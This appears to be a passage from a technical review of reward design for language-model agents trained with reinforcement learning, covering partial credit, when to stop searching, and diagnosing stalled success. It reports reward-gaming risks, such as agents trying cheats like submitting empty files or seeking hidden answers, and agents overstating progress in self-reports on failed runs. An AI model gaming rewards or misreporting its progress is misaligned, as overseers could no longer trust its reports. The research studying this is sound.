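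The new method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), rewards each action by how likely a teacher would be to take it. The teacher knows the posterior but not the hidden answer, and it looks ahead to judge whether more evidence is worth the delay. With two cups left, lifting one scores about 0, while naming cup 4 scores −7.42 even when cup 4 is right. The agent tries several next turns from the same point in a game, and the update compares them, so the reward applies directly to the decision to answer or continue.

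Training reduced the share of early answers to between 44% and 46%. The agent answered at most 2.2% of the time when its own list still named several answers and the evidence was insufficient. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average, with gains for all three models on all three sets of tasks, including two sets not used in training. When the same kind of update rewarded only the final answer, accuracy fell by 1.0 point on average.

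The agent improved because it waited for more evidence before answering, not because it got better at finding or reading evidence. Sin and colleagues split the 18.1-point gain on the training games into two parts. Answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, and answering less accurately with the same amount of evidence took away 8.5. The trained agent's steps were about as informative as the untrained model's.

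### Rewarding the belief as well as the action

Sin and colleagues tested also rewarding the agent for writing an accurate list. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and trained each version on the same amount of data. HiddenGames contains the training games, Pro-Worlds has visual puzzles, and RoboQuest takes place in simulated kitchens.

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
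| Action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Action and belief | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Belief only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

Adding the belief reward made almost no difference on the training games and lowered accuracy on RoboQuest by nearly 10 points. Repeated runs of the method varied by up to 4 points, so the RoboQuest drop is the only clear effect. Rewarding only the belief did not help on any of the three sets. That version also dropped a rule that withheld positive credit from actions the teacher considered poor, which may have worsened its results.

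The belief reward raised the share of turns with an exactly correct list on HiddenGames from 39% to 57%, but it also made the agent rely on its list too much. When the list named a single answer, the agent gave an answer 98% of the time if the evidence supported it and 95% of the time if several answers were still possible. Without the belief reward, the figures were 83% and 44%, so the agent was more likely to take another step when it had narrowed the list too early.

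However, correcting early answers made some agents more likely to stall. RLVB left 19% of HiddenGames episodes unanswered, compared with 7% for the untrained models that wrote no list. Nearly all the unanswered episodes were in the game MineSweeper, where further steps often revealed nothing new, but the agent had not learned to give its best guess before time ran out. The reward gave it little reason to learn this, since it penalized an early answer far more than an unnecessary step. In the stopping example, this is like raising the penalty for a mistake while barely penalizing requests.

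A simple check in the surrounding program was no substitute for training. The program rejected the agent's first answer and asked it to check that it had enough evidence. This raised the accuracy of the untrained models by 6.1 to 11.3 points on RoboQuest but changed it by no more than 1.9 points on the other two sets. The rule Zhang and colleagues enforced worked better in their setting, perhaps because it used judgments the agents were already making accurately. On the table-top games, by contrast, an agent that answered too early had often already narrowed its list to one answer, so it mostly gave the same answer when asked to check again.

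RLVB needs a program that can calculate the posterior, which is possible in a game but not for a real accident file. A designer could train on simulated cases and hope the habit carries over. Gains of 14 to 33 points on RoboQuest, which has no exact posterior, give some support for this.

### Rewarding the choice to search and the choice to go on

When no exact posterior is available, a designer can estimate how reliable the agent's conclusions are. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (Sun, Wu and Mao, 2026) does this for agents that answer factual questions. At each step, the agent either searches or continues with what it already knows, then writes a short conclusion. The method has the model write that conclusion several more times and measures how uncertain the model is about the words. A curve fitted before training converts this uncertainty into an estimated accuracy, R.

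The method scores continuing without a search as R − b, where b is a fixed reference level for that model. It scores a search as R with the search results minus R without them. In the investigator's case, with b set at 0.6 for illustration, the scores might be as follows.

| Situation | Reliability before searching | Reliability after searching | Score for going on | Score for searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
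| Already knows enough | 0.85 | 0.87 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| Needs a record that exists | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Needs a record that does not exist | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |

Moving on scores higher in the first row and searching scores higher in the second, as a designer would want. In the third row, searching scores higher even though it finds nothing. An agent with an unreliable conclusion and a useless source can therefore improve its score by continuing to search, which is the behaviour Zhang and colleagues observed. The limit of four searches per question kept this from continuing for long.

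Sun and colleagues average the scores over an attempt instead of adding them up, so an agent cannot raise its reward just by taking more steps. Unlike HiPRAG's bonus, this average counts even when the answer is wrong. Its weight is only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for the correct format, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.4 and a right answer earns at least 0.6.

They tested the two scores separately on a 3-billion-parameter model, with seven sets of questions.

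| Reward added to the answer and format rewards | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| For searching only | 62.3% |
| For going on only | 63.4% |
| For both | 65.9% |

The two scores together added 4.7 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. Rewarding the choice to go on helped more than rewarding useful searches, although most evidence rewards are given only for the searches. When the researchers used the model's raw confidence instead of converting uncertainty to accuracy, accuracy was 61.9%, hardly better than with neither score.

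A 7-billion-parameter model also learned to search more where searching was more useful. Compared with a model trained with HiPRAG, it made 20.9% fewer searches on questions that needed one fact and 6.6% more on questions that needed several. It answered 69.3% of all questions correctly, while the HiPRAG model answered 67.2% correctly. Each training update took 14.6% longer because the model had to write the extra conclusions.

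These scores apply to the steps before the final answer. The final answer still earns rewards only for being correct and in the right format. The agent therefore learns when it can skip another search, but it gets no separate reward for deciding to end the case. The decision reward in the investigation study covers that choice, but it requires a record of whether each training case had enough evidence to close.

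## Partial credit on long tasks that are rarely finished

Learning when to stop matters only if the agent can sometimes finish. On long jobs, such as rebuilding a company's damaged database, an agent may finish only a few attempts in a hundred. It learns little from the completion reward, so partial credit should help most on these jobs.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast the learning signal fades as tasks get longer. They use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average policy update with the random variation around it. If an agent gets each of a task's n steps right with probability p and is rewarded only for completion, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). When p is 0.9, going from 44 steps to 88 makes it ten times smaller. If the reward is instead the share of steps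 the agent got right, the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under some further conditions, so the same change makes it only 1.4 times smaller. Crediting each step separately is better still, and the ratio even grows with n if the steps are independent.

A strong signal makes a reward easier to learn from, but the agent may still learn something other than how to finish.

### Counting the checks an attempt passes

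Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a language model to do command-line tasks, such as finding the code change that introduced a fault and repairing it. A program called a verifier runs several checks on the result, and the attempt succeeds only if it passes them all. Many training tasks were too hard for the model to finish, so the researchers set the reward to the number of passed checks divided by 20.

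The reward depends on the number of checks passed, not the fraction, because the tasks differ in size. The median task has four checks and the largest has about 35, and each check is meant to represent roughly the same amount of work. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, although the fraction is the same. An earlier version used the fraction, with a cap of 0.4 on failed attempts and a reward of 1 for success, but the paper gives no results for it.

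| Checks passed | Completion reward | Capped ratio | Count divided by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 19 of 20 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

With the count, the last check earns 0.05 like every other check, with no extra reward for finishing. This matters when finishing is risky. Suppose an agent has passed 19 of 20 checks and could try one more repair, which will either pass the last check or break two others. With the count, the repair is worth trying only if it has more than a 67% chance of working. With the capped ratio, a 6% chance is enough, and with the completion reward, any chance above zero is enough.

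When there is no such risk, a reward based on the number of checks passed does not favor stopping early. Passing another check always earns more, later rewards are not discounted, and the verifier also grades attempts that reach the time or turn limit.

Yang and colleagues tested their models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. These are the scores before training and at the best point in each run.

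| Training reward | Starting model | Training tasks | Before | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | Original model | An existing public set | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Count of passed checks | Fine-tuned model | 37,484 unfiltered tasks | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Count of passed checks (main run) | Fine-tuned model | 15,000 selected tasks | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The gains are much larger with partial credit, but the main run and the completion-only run also used different starting models and training tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the reward. The main run also had a pretrained critic and a fix that kept the training software consistent with the software that generated the attempts. In the completion-only run, the critic started from scratch, and its predictions were so poor that they made the updates noisier for about half of the recorded steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge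 that they have not yet run a comparison that changes only the reward.

The training algorithm probably contributed to the result, along with the count. With the same reward and the same 15,000 tasks, a model trained with GRPO scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates, while the main run, which used PPO and a critic, had reached 56.2% after 10. However, two early scores are weak evidence about GRPO.

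The main run did not show a plateau on almost-solved tasks. Its average training reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 updates and then barely changed, while the share of benchmark tasks it finished rose from about 56% to 64%. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, in which the reward rises but the share of finished tasks does not, although the two measures here come from different tasks.

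Most of the improvement was on tasks of medium difficulty, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest group, it rose only from 30% to 33%, possibly because the training system started more attempts than it needed and cancelled the slowest ones, which tend to be on hard tasks. In one update it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts, and the model couldn't learn from any partial progress in them.

The model's attempts also grew longer during training, from an average of about 10 turns to 21, before levelling off. In one detailed evaluation, the trained model averaged 94.4 turns, compared with 31.5 for the fine-tuned model it started from. On six tasks it failed, it ran for 164 to 473 turns before timing out. Some of its extra success may have come from a higher turn limit. The paper gives a limit of 60 turns for its main tests, but its case studies allowed the trained model 500 turns and the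 starting model 100.

In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the same reward led to uncontrolled growth in the number of turns. The researchers mention two changes to the reward that failed to limit this growth, but they describe only one, a length penalty. With that penalty, attempts still grew past 50 turns. The main run used no length penalty.

### A progress score that agrees with the final test

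A scoring system can give credit for progress and still give much more for finishing. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 long tasks in which a program has the correct result of every stage. For one task, the program creates a complete set of records for a shop, saves them as files, and then damages the files in known ways, such as adding duplicates. The agent has to build a clean database from the damaged files. Because the program still has the original records, it can score the agent's work after every turn.

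The score, Φ, runs from 0 to 1. The shop task has nine parts, including the main tables, the links between them and a summary. Each part scores no higher than the weakest part it depends on, so totals that look correct get no credit if they come from a wrong table. Φ falls if the agent damages finished work, and it reaches 1 only when the verifier would accept the files.

The agent earns 0.25 times the change in Φ on each turn, and another 1 for submitting work that the verifier accepts. Its total reward is therefore 1.25 if it succeeds and at most 0.25 if it fails.

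This looks like potential-based shaping, but Hu and colleagues deliberately don't set the potential to zero at the end, which that method's guarantee requires. If they did, all the attempts in a group without a success would tie again. To see how common such groups are, they sampled 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the shop task, half from an untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half from the trained one. None of the 192 attempts succeeded, but Φ varied within every group.

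In one group of the trained model's attempts, five ran out of room for text, two submitted an incomplete database, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. That last attempt earned 0.25 and would have earned 1.25 by submitting. A rejected submission had no penalty, so the reward gave the agent no reason not to submit.

Without the guarantee, the reward can favour a policy that succeeds less often, as ELLA's bonuses can. Suppose one policy succeeds 5% of the time and its failures end with an average Φ of 0.9, while another succeeds 15% of the time and its failures end with an average Φ of 0.1. The first gets an average reward of 0.28 and the second 0.21. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. But the untrained model finished only about 3% of the tasks, so most of the differences that matter early in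 training are smaller than that.

They also tested whether an agent could earn Φ without doing the work. For every task, they tried 14 kinds of cheating, such as submitting empty files, copying the input or looking for the hidden answers, and kept the task only if every attempt scored zero. This rules out the tricks the researchers thought of, though an agent may still learn others during training. The programs for scoring progress, verifying the result and producing reference solutions share no code, so a mistake in one should not carry over to the others.

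The most direct test of the reward used a 9-billion-parameter model and 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs. The average score includes credit for partly correct work.

| Training | Average score | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Completion reward only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Completion reward plus Φ itself on every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |
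| Completion reward plus the change in Φ | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |

Training with the completion reward alone produced no measurable improvement. Rewarding changes in Φ raised the average score, but the rise from 6% to 11% reflects only one more task, two instead of one. Using Φ itself as the reward on every turn rewarded the agent repeatedly for the same progress. That version also credited each turn only with that turn's reward, and more of its attempts ran out of room before submitting.

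Partial credit also reduced the GPU time for each update to 9.0 hours, from 16.7 with the completion reward alone. The method discards any group in which every attempt earns the same reward and samples a new one, and it has to do this more often without partial credit.

Larger models improved more clearly, but the main results compare them only with their untrained versions. The 27-billion-parameter model solved five of the 18 tasks at least once, up from three. A 320-billion-parameter model succeeded in 37% of its attempts at a set of Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, up from 29%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%. Training seems to have made this model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without increasing the number it could solve.

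### Crediting the intermediate results of a solution

For many problems, a designer has a worked solution but no program that can score each stage. Fu and colleagues divide the solution into a series of results, such as the lemmas in a proof, ending with the final answer. In their method, progressive point matching, a language model reads each attempt and counts how many of these results the attempt has reached. The reward for each part of the attempt is the increase in the count during that part.

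An agent that finds a different route to the answer might skip some of the listed results. The method therefore counts a result as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it. A correct answer counts as reaching every listed result, so it earns the maximum however the agent found it.

Rewarding each increase in the count gives the same optimal policies as the completion reward, provided that some policy can reach the answer every time. The increases add up to the final count, and only an attempt that reaches the answer gets the full count. A policy can therefore get the maximum average reward only by always succeeding.

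If no available policy always succeeds, the two rewards can rank policies differently. Point matching may give a higher score to a policy that reliably gets close than to one that sometimes solves the problem.

Fu and colleagues compared the rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems that take a longer chain of reasoning as n increases. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text for each method.

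| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Completion reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Point matching, credit to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, credit to each quarter | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, crediting each quarter of the attempt worked slightly worse than the completion reward. On the middle set, it led to about five times as many solved problems. On the longest problems, crediting the whole attempt no longer helped, but crediting each quarter doubled the success rate. Partial credit was most useful where success was rare, but on the longest problems it also had to go to the part of the attempt that made the progress.

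On ordinary competition mathematics, where the untrained model already solved many of the problems, point matching scored 2.5 points higher than the completion reward on HMMT25 and 2.5 points lower on AIME25.

The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. Point matching did better than every other method they tried, including giving the model the opening of a worked solution. In tests that allowed 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens did better than the one trained with a limit of 8,000.

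The model never solved a problem in training with the shorter limit, so it learned only from intermediate results. With the longer limit, it could sometimes solve one, and it learned to guess early and stop. Fu and colleagues suspect that pressure to finish within the limit caused the early guessing. The reward also didn't discourage guessing, because the model kept all the credit it had already earned even if its answer was wrong.

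### When failed attempts all look the same

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give a simple condition for partial credit to help when every attempt in a group fails. If the reward is O + βΦ, where O is the completion reward and Φ measures progress, its variance within a group is

Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ).

When every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them and only the middle term can be above zero. For that term to be above zero, the attempts must make different amounts of progress.

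When Li and Shi tried partial credit on software repair, failed attempts did not get to different stages. They wanted to give credit for the share of hidden tests that a repair passed, but no attempt passed any. Their other test was on proving algebra theorems, where a proof-checking program counts the goals that remain after each step. Failed attempts at these proofs did get to different stages. With the completion reward alone, about 16 of 40 updates had no effect because every attempt had failed. With credit for each goal removed, every update had an effect.

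In five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, partial credit reduced the average number of updates needed to reach 90% success from 7.0 to 4.4. All the stable runs with either reward eventually reached 100%, so partial credit sped up learning but didn't raise the final success rate. It also seemed to make training more reliable, since one of the five completion-only runs collapsed. With a 30-billion-parameter model and the same optimizer, three of five completion-only runs collapsed and none of the runs with partial credit did.

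Li and Shi had seen much larger speed-ups in early single runs, but these disappeared when they repeated the experiments. This is a reason to be cautious about the results of Yang et al. and Hu et al., who report one training run per setting.

A designer can check the condition before training by sampling a few groups from the untrained agent and seeing whether progress varies within them. Progress varied in all 24 groups of the shop task, but in only about a fifth of the all-wrong groups in Huang and colleagues' search experiments. Passing this test doesn't make a reward safe, because in Shang and colleagues' theory, progress that the agent can already reach also draws a policy towards almost solving a task.

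### Step values that depend on success

Some methods that seem to give partial credit also need successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several of them on a simple puzzle. The agent sees a list of connections in a star-shaped network and must find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved it.

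VinePPO scores a reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success. It has the model complete the solution several times each from just before and just after the step, then compares the success rates. If none of the completions succeed, both rates are 0 and the step gets no credit, however useful it was. VinePPO and a related method never got the model to solve the hard puzzle, even with about five times as much training time as the ordinary method. All the methods worked on a small version of the puzzle that the model could solve about 20% of the time before training.

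Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to complete the solutions. These models solved 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles, so roughly half or more of the steps now had a nonzero value. The model in training still never succeeded, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words. The researchers think the stronger models worked too differently from the one in training. A step that helps a strong model finish may not help a model that cannot carry out the remaining steps.

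This is a failure of one way to measure progress, not of partial credit in general. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test a reward for checkable progress, such as tracing a branch correctly to its end. The scores for database repair and point matching can rise even if no attempt ever succeeds, unlike the step values in VinePPO.

An agent can also learn something other than finishing from a signal that varies between attempts. On command-line tasks, Li and Shi penalized destructive actions such as deleting files. Such actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, but the success rate did not improve. It was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the noise. They also found that credit for correct form, such as well-formed proof commands, could hold back performance once the agent had mastered the task. They recommend giving credit only for progress that the solution needs,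 such as removing a goal from a proof.

Changing the training tasks did solve the hard puzzle. When half of the puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve them from the completion reward alone and then began to solve the hard ones. Easier puzzles did not always help. The model learned to explore only two branches before answering when the easier puzzles had two branches of five nodes, and when they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Mixing all three kinds with the hard puzzles worked, so the designer did not have to know in advance which kind would teach the right skill. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and it required easier tasks that the model could sometimes solve.

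## Telling this plateau from other causes of stalled success

A completion rate can stop rising for many reasons, and only some of them involve partial credit. The agent may have too little evidence or too few turns, or the task may be broken so that nothing the agent does counts as finishing. These problems look the same on a chart of finished tasks, so the designer has to measure what happens earlier in each attempt.

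### Following attempts from evidence to answer

Suppose three investigators each solve 27% of their cases, and none ever solves a case without reading all the key records.

| Investigator | Attempts that find all the evidence | Of those, attempts that end with an answer | Of those answers, share that are right | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches poorly | 30% | 100% | 90% | 27% |
| Rarely answers | 90% | 33% | 90% | 27% |
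| Misreads the evidence | 90% | 100% | 30% | 27% |

An evidence reward would mainly help the investigator that searches poorly, since the other two already find nearly all the evidence.

Unanswered attempts need to be counted separately from wrong answers, because combining them can change the diagnosis. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of six agents by whether their searches had returned any document that was enough to work out the answer. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave no answer on 38.0% of questions, mostly because it ran out of room for text. Its searches had returned no such document in 56.9% of all its failures, but in only 39.0% of its wrong answers. Judging by all its failures, the agent seems mainly to need better searching, but judging by wrong answers alone, it seems mainly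 to need better use of evidence. Together, the figures imply that about three in five of the unanswered attempts had found no such document, so most were not almost solved.

The designer also has to decide when an agent "has" a piece of evidence. In one case from *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), three of the four relevant web pages appeared in an agent's search results, but it opened none of them and named the wrong mosque. Counting search results would give it credit for evidence it never read. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) therefore keeps separate counts of wrong answers given without reading anything and wrong answers given after reading a relevant passage, though the agent may need more than one passage.

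An agent's own progress reports are a poor substitute for these measurements. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) examined 102 failed runs by GPT 5.5. The model reported at least 80% progress in 18 of them and 100% in seven. Human reviewers checked 40 failed runs in which the model had used up its allowed actions. At their best point, these runs had completed 56.2% of the task on average. Eight reached 80% and none reached 100%.

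### Giving the agent the evidence

The success rate among attempts that found the evidence can be misleading, because those attempts may have had easier cases. Huang and colleagues had this problem when they compared answers at equal coverage. A designer can avoid it by giving the agent the evidence for every case.

*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes research agents to misleading claims, tested GPT-5.4 with and without supplying the evidence. The model solved 12 of 100 tasks when it had to find the evidence itself, 91 when given all the original records along with a false summary, and all 100 when given the records without the summary. It could use the evidence, and its main difficulty was collecting it.

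The same test can also reveal an agent that doesn't stop searching. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave two search agents a decisive passage at the start and let them search further. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. But Nemotron still used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 attempts.

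In another experiment, Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron passages containing the answer and no search tool, and it committed to an answer 99.7% of the time. The two experiments used different questions and settings, but the contrast suggests that Nemotron could write an answer and that the option to keep searching interfered.

When an agent has the evidence but doesn't answer, the reward may favour not answering, or training may have stalled even though answering would get more reward. To tell these apart, the designer can take a sample of unfinished attempts, make the agent answer from the point where it had the evidence, and score the results with the full training reward. If the forced answers score lower on average than the original attempts, the reward favours not answering, and if they score higher, the agent hasn't learned to take the better option. This test reflects the agent's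 current accuracy, which is what matters for its next updates.

### Checking the progress score

A high progress score may also be wrong. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* tests this by comparing progress scores with final success. The researchers collected attempts by partly trained agents on synthetic websites and scored each attempt in three ways. A surface score rewarded visible activity, such as clicks and form entries. A judge model estimated progress from the page as displayed. The third score was based on the website's records, such as whether the right product was in the cart.

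They then asked how often attempts with a given score succeeded, and how often those above 0.8 failed (the high-progress failure rate).

The score based on the website's records was the most reliable. For example, about 70% of attempts with a score of 0.7 succeeded, and its high-progress failure rate was much lower than the others'. The judge was more reliable than the surface score but overrated attempts where the page looked right but a hidden database field was wrong. The surface score was high for many attempts in which the agent clicked and typed without meeting the task's requirements.

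That 70% is a little odd, because the score is meant to count conditions that a finished task must meet. An attempt that leaves any of them unmet should always fail. Some of the conditions were probably not strictly necessary, such as visiting a page the agent could bypass.

The high-progress failure rate doesn't distinguish an inaccurate score from an agent that doesn't finish. An investigator that reads all five key records but never answers has a rate of 100%, even though its score is accurate. The researchers classed any failure scoring above 0.8 as a reward mismatch, unless the task was impossible or the website had rejected an update. That rule would attribute this investigator's failures to the reward rather than the agent. Telling the two causes apart requires reading a sample of the high-scoring failures to see what was left to do.

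Checking for impossible tasks first is a good idea. Before repairs, the researchers could find a way to complete only 48.6% of tasks. One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30, but the "Add to cart" button did not change the cart's contents and no button could place the order, so an agent could make progress but never finish. When the researchers left out their check for impossible tasks, the trained agent's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%. Removing the partial credit instead lowered it to 42.6%, so broken tasks did at least as much harm as the lack of a progress reward.

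### Splitting the reward

The designer should also check which attempts earn the reward. *Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a command-line agent whose reward rose with the number of checks it passed. Across 4,352 attempts, failures received 50.09% of all the reward. Failures averaged 0.41 and successes 1.01, but 158 failures earned at least 1. Forty-eight failures passed every scenario check that ran and missed only the final requirement. Failures in which the agent declared the job done within ten turns averaged 0.47, more than failures in general.

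The share of reward that goes to failures depends heavily on how common they are. With the same two averages, failures would receive about 98% of the reward if only 1% of attempts succeeded. The averages are a better guide to whether finishing the task increases the reward.

When a reward has several parts, each part should be plotted separately, because a rising total can look like progress while accuracy falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent with a five-part reward. The agent gained reward for correct answers and for answers supported by the retrieved text, and lost reward for extra searches, repeated searches and invalid tool calls. Between updates 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

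Training later collapsed at update 1,302, with attempts reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at update 1,416. The second collapse suggested that the root cause was the reward rather than the limit.

### Near-completion in deployed models

Agents often come close to finishing in settings where nobody has varied the reward. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line jobs, such as repairing a data pipeline or reproducing an experiment. A program scored each part of a job and combined the scores into a total between 0 and 1, and the pass mark was 0.95.

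| Final score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |
| From 0.05 to just under 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| 0.95 or higher | 50 | 6.4% |

The middle group includes 90 near misses with scores of at least 0.75, almost twice the number of passes. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the jobs.

Li and colleagues also recorded how 660 of the 732 unsuccessful runs ended. In 79% the agent was still working when its time ran out, usually after 90 minutes, and in 19% it stopped by itself. Most of the rest ended in software errors. The runs that timed out were generally far from done, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

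Of the 124 runs in which the agent quit early, only 14 scored 0.75 or more. Seven of those 14 were by different models on the same legal task, each with about twenty minutes left. Hidden tests determined most of the score, so the agents could not see what they had missed. Because all seven models stopped at nearly the same point, missing information about the task is a more likely explanation than a separate stopping problem in each model.

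These results show that deployed models often make progress without finishing. The benchmark did not vary how the models were trained, so it cannot establish whether shaping rewards caused this.

*Terminal-RSI* gives a reason to doubt that shaping is always responsible. In the first training stage, the model imitated successful attempts and received no reward for progress. Its average score on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench rose from 0.21 to 0.29, but it completed none of the 46 jobs before or after. The next stage, reinforcement learning with partial credit, raised the average score only to 0.30 and the number of completed jobs to two. The gap between progress and completion therefore appeared without partial credit and narrowed slightly with it, although two jobs is a small number.

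### A plateau without partial credit

Verma reports a contrary case from an earlier version of the search agent, which earned reward only for correct final answers. Its performance rose until around update 2,000, then levelled off below that of a smaller published agent. Rewarding partly correct answers and changing the training algorithm raised the plateau only somewhat.

The turn limit caused part of the plateau. Some questions required the agent to find one fact and then use it to search for another, and the agent ran out of turns before it could finish. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on these questions by about 15 points. When an agent is cut off this way, the task can look almost solved because the agent has useful evidence but no answer, even though the turn limit stopped it rather than the reward.

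The description of the search tool also mattered, though it is less clear how much. After Verma rewrote it and continued training from update 2,000 to 2,650, accuracy on held-out questions rose strongly while the training score barely changed. The 650 extra updates may account for some of that gain. When Verma changed only the description's wording at test time, accuracy improved by about one point on average.

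A designer can test whether a turn limit is causing the stall by giving the same saved agent more turns without further training. Episode length alone is hard to interpret. Attempts grew longer under *T1*'s test-count reward while success rose, but agents whose search tool had failed spent extra turns on more useless searches. In *Terminal-RSI*, two runs started from the same model and used different rewards. Reward rose in both, but average length fell from 75.8 to 61.4 turns in one and rose from 83.8 to 116.8 in the other. A more informative measure is whether the later turns still find new evidence or pass new checks.

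Training software can also discard the attempts an agent needs to learn from. In a mathematics run, Verma turned on a commonly recommended setting that excludes attempts cut off by the length limit. Many good attempts were long, so the setting removed most of the batch and learning stalled. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

Sometimes the test is too small to show whether success has stalled. With 36 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. One of Verma's saved agents scored 66.7% on a small set of TriviaQA questions and 55.6% on 500. Even with 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points for one agent and about 6.2 points for the difference between two agents tested on separate samples, so a slow improvement can easily look like a plateau.

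### Matching measurements to causes

| Measurements | Likely cause | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Low coverage, but most attempts with the evidence succeed | Poor searching | Supply the evidence on every case |
| High coverage, many missing answers, and forced answers earn less than continuing | The reward favours stopping short | Remove the reward for continuing and retrain from the same saved agent |
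| High coverage, many missing answers, and forced answers earn more than continuing | Training has stalled before closure | Switch to the completion reward alone, or add easier cases that the agent sometimes finishes |
| High coverage and many wrong answers | The agent misreads its evidence | Give the same evidence to a stronger model |
| Attempts reach the limit while still finding new evidence | The limit is too low | Raise the limit without further training |
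| High progress scores, but much of the work is missing or wrong | The progress score is inaccurate | Score the same attempts from the system's own records |
| No agent ever completes certain tasks | The tasks may be broken | Run a known solution through the final check |
| Total reward rises while completions fall | The agent is earning more from another part of the reward | Retrain from the same saved agent without that part |
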